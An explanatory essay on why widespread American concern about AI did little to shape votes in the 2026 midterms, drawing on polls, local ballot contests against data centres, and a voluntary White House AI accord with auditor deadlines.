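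Support for regulation is also high in Britain. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. Both surveys predate the American alarm, so they can't show whether it reached other countries. They show that the spread of AI doesn't by itself produce the same level of worry everywhere, because South Korea has plenty of technology.

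### Where AI ranked in the November election

In October AP-NORC asked 1,119 American adults which issues were among the most important to their vote. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. That 35% is a lot for a subject that barely featured in earlier elections. But people could name as many issues as they liked, so someone could name AI even if it had no effect on their vote.

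Other pollsters found the same top issues. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest in a Gallup survey. In that survey, 30% of voters called data-centre construction extremely important, compared with 47% for Iran.

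When voters have to choose a single issue, very few choose AI. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), a survey of about 80,000 voters across all 50 states, about four in ten said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten said the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last in his firm's post-election polling, with 1% saying it drove their vote. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports his remarks from a Newsweek webinar but gives no sample size, so the exact figure calls for some caution.

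If these polls are roughly right, AI mattered to about a third of voters but decided the vote of about one in a hundred. A politician who looks only at the first figure will overestimate the reward for acting on AI. Senior congressional staff had not made that mistake. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that only 6% of them put AI and data centres among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. Republican and Democratic staff gave nearly the same answers.

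### Voting against data centres

On the same day, voters in many towns and counties did act against data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. The side opposed to development won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests on data centres. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised them and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for data centres and other developments.

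These places aren't a random sample of the country, since contests usually take place where people have already organised. But national polls lean the same way. The *National Pre-election Study* (2026) surveyed 3,915 likely voters in the last week of October; 52% said new data centres were bad for the country and 26% said they were good. Quinnipiac found that 72% would oppose an AI data centre in their own community and 21% would support one.

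People objected to data centres because of higher electricity bills, water use and environmental damage. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the previous year. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups also raised less practical objections. They called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the centres would bring more surveillance. When told that the centres support services such as Netflix, people replied that Netflix already worked fine.

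Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same webinar, thinks wider anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centres, but he also warned against dismissing the practical objections as irrational. His view is plausible but hard to test with ballot results, because a parent worried about AI and a neighbour who hates the noise cast the same vote. The 40 victories over data centres therefore do not by themselves show that voters were worried about extinction.

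### Few people on the streets

Protest is a more demanding measure of concern than a poll because it takes more time. When the New York City Council held a hearing on AI safety in early October, the Associated Press photographed people with signs outside City Hall and described them in the caption as "a small group". In June 2025, a few dozen people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office. These examples are not a full count, and smaller events may go unreported, but a very large march would be hard to miss.

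The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so Quinnipiac's 73% represents nearly 200 million concerned people. If one in ten thousand of them had joined a single march, almost 20,000 people would have marched.

The nuclear freeze campaign shows that a danger nobody has experienced can draw large crowds and become more visible without becoming the issue that decides elections. The campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Its demand was simple, and churches and local groups had spent years organising. About a million people marched in New York on 12 June 1982, and that November voters in eight of nine states approved measures supporting a freeze. But a recession dominated that year's congressional elections, and the governments did not adopt the freeze.

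### What might explain the gap

The best-supported explanation is that other problems affect people more now. The issues at the top of every ranking were ones that voters could see in their bills or on the news each night. For example, health insurance subsidies expired at the end of 2025, and the research organisation KFF estimated that people who had received them would pay 114% more on average to keep the same plan. The risk of an AI catastrophe does not raise household bills in this way. Members of the British panel stayed worried about the climate during the pandemic, which suggests that people can worry about many things at once. But each person has only one vote in each race, and may cast it based on a more immediate problem.

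There is also good evidence that people have no obvious way to act on their concern. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told AP that he feared for his job and mentioned the killer robots of *The Terminator*, then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". One interview proves little, but the election provides a useful comparison. Voters who had a yes-or-no question about data centres on their ballot answered it decisively. Most ballots had no similar question about advanced AI, so a voter who feared it would have had to work out which candidate would do more about it. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, admitted that his side doesn't yet have a strong set of policies to offer on jobs.

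That choice is harder because neither party "owns" the issue. Political scientists say a party owns an issue when voters trust it more than its rival to deal with it, and parties tend to campaign on the issues they own. KFF found that 42% of registered voters trusted the Democrats on health costs and 22% trusted the Republicans, but few Americans told AP-NORC that either party had an advantage on AI. Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the local votes on data centres. Leading the Future, a political network that launched with about $100 million in backing from technology investors and others, supported candidates from both parties.

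This could change, because Democrats are more worried than Republicans. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. YouGov found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered its risks very serious. If Democrats campaigned on AI, the issue would probably become more prominent, but Republicans might become less willing to act on it.

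Weakly held answers must account for some of the gap, since support for a halt moved from 30% to 48% when the options changed. Quinnipiac's figures were stable from March to September, but this is weaker evidence of firm opinions than it seems, because if many people switch sides at random between polls, the switches largely cancel out. A pollster could check by questioning the same people again, as researchers did with the British panel. The data-centre votes suggest that at least some attitudes connected with AI are firm enough to last until polling day.

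The idea that daily use makes people comfortable with AI has the least support. Chapman found that heavy users of AI worry about it less, but David Brancaccio, who reported the survey for Marketplace, couldn't tell whether familiarity had reassured them or enthusiasts had used it more. The same problem arose with nanotechnology. Other findings point the opposite way. Americans used AI more in 2026 while thinking worse of it, and AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, though young people generally use AI more. Using a chatbot every day may still make people think they would lose something from a halt, even if it doesn't make AI seem safe.

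Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against each other. One way would be to show voters pairs of imaginary candidates who differ on AI, prices and party, and see how much each difference affects their choice. For now, pressing costs and the lack of an obvious action seem to be the best-supported explanations. They probably reinforce each other, because a voter who is worried about her insurance has less reason to study a candidate's AI policy.

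### What governments did anyway

Officials acted on AI even though few people based their vote on it. On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's resignation, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains in "What's In A Name?" that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, and that an executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use it. This is a problem for campaigners who use "superintelligence" to mean AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, because Americans who tell pollsters they support a ban on superintelligence may now be thinking of chatbots.

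The accord now has deadlines. "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. In September, Washington also announced a dialogue with China on AI, including a channel for handling incidents, according to Axios (September 2026).

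Stricter proposals have done less well. The British government declined to support the bill to ban superintelligence. Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage, but in the Reuters/Ipsos poll 73% of Americans thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, while 23% put staying ahead first. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

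The accord's commitments are also voluntary, although 86% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Politicians can more easily ignore a majority that large when few of its members will base their vote on the issue. AP-NORC found that 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but most of them had other reasons to vote for or against his party.

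Data centres are an example of how politicians respond when they expect an issue to lose them votes. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who belong to opposing parties, both became more sceptical of data-centre development as the election approached. Mamo took this as a sign that public resistance was growing, though he hadn't seen their private polling. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so the shift didn't decide either race by itself.

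### Was it the public, the insiders or the incidents?

Public concern best explains the defeats of data centres, because voters themselves rejected them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is about the Hugging Face break-in and is mainly a result of it. Public anger may have made the state keener to sue, but without the break-in the state would have had no such case.

Public concern seems to have affected the timing of the accord. The break-in became public in the summer, but governments reached the accord only in September, within weeks of the public alarm and just over a month before an election. Negotiations take time, however, so officials may have started work because of the break-in and finished in September by coincidence. Politicians also couldn't know in advance how little AI would matter on polling day, and the senators who spoke out in September may have feared an electoral backlash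 that never came.

The accord's terms look more like the work of insiders than of voters. Earlier in September, Amodei had promised to admit independent evaluators to Anthropic, and the accord includes a similar role for outside auditors. Other executives had endorsed a slowdown in principle, but the announced timetable doesn't require anyone to slow down. Quinnipiac's results suggest that voters would have made the standards compulsory.

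Persuading elites can also work without mass public alarm. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York enacted a similar one that December. The public in both states was far less alarmed then than it was a year later. But the laws required disclosure rather than a halt, which made them easier for companies to accept.

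Most plausibly, the break-in made the danger harder to dismiss, public alarm made it urgent, and company leaders and officials decided how far to go. The evidence is strongest for the last claim, because we can compare the accord's terms with what each side wanted. The accord's first deadlines will test the other two. If companies meet them after the public has moved on, officials and executives must have had their own reasons to act. If the dates slip and no one in Washington objects, public pressure probably mattered more than the November results suggest.
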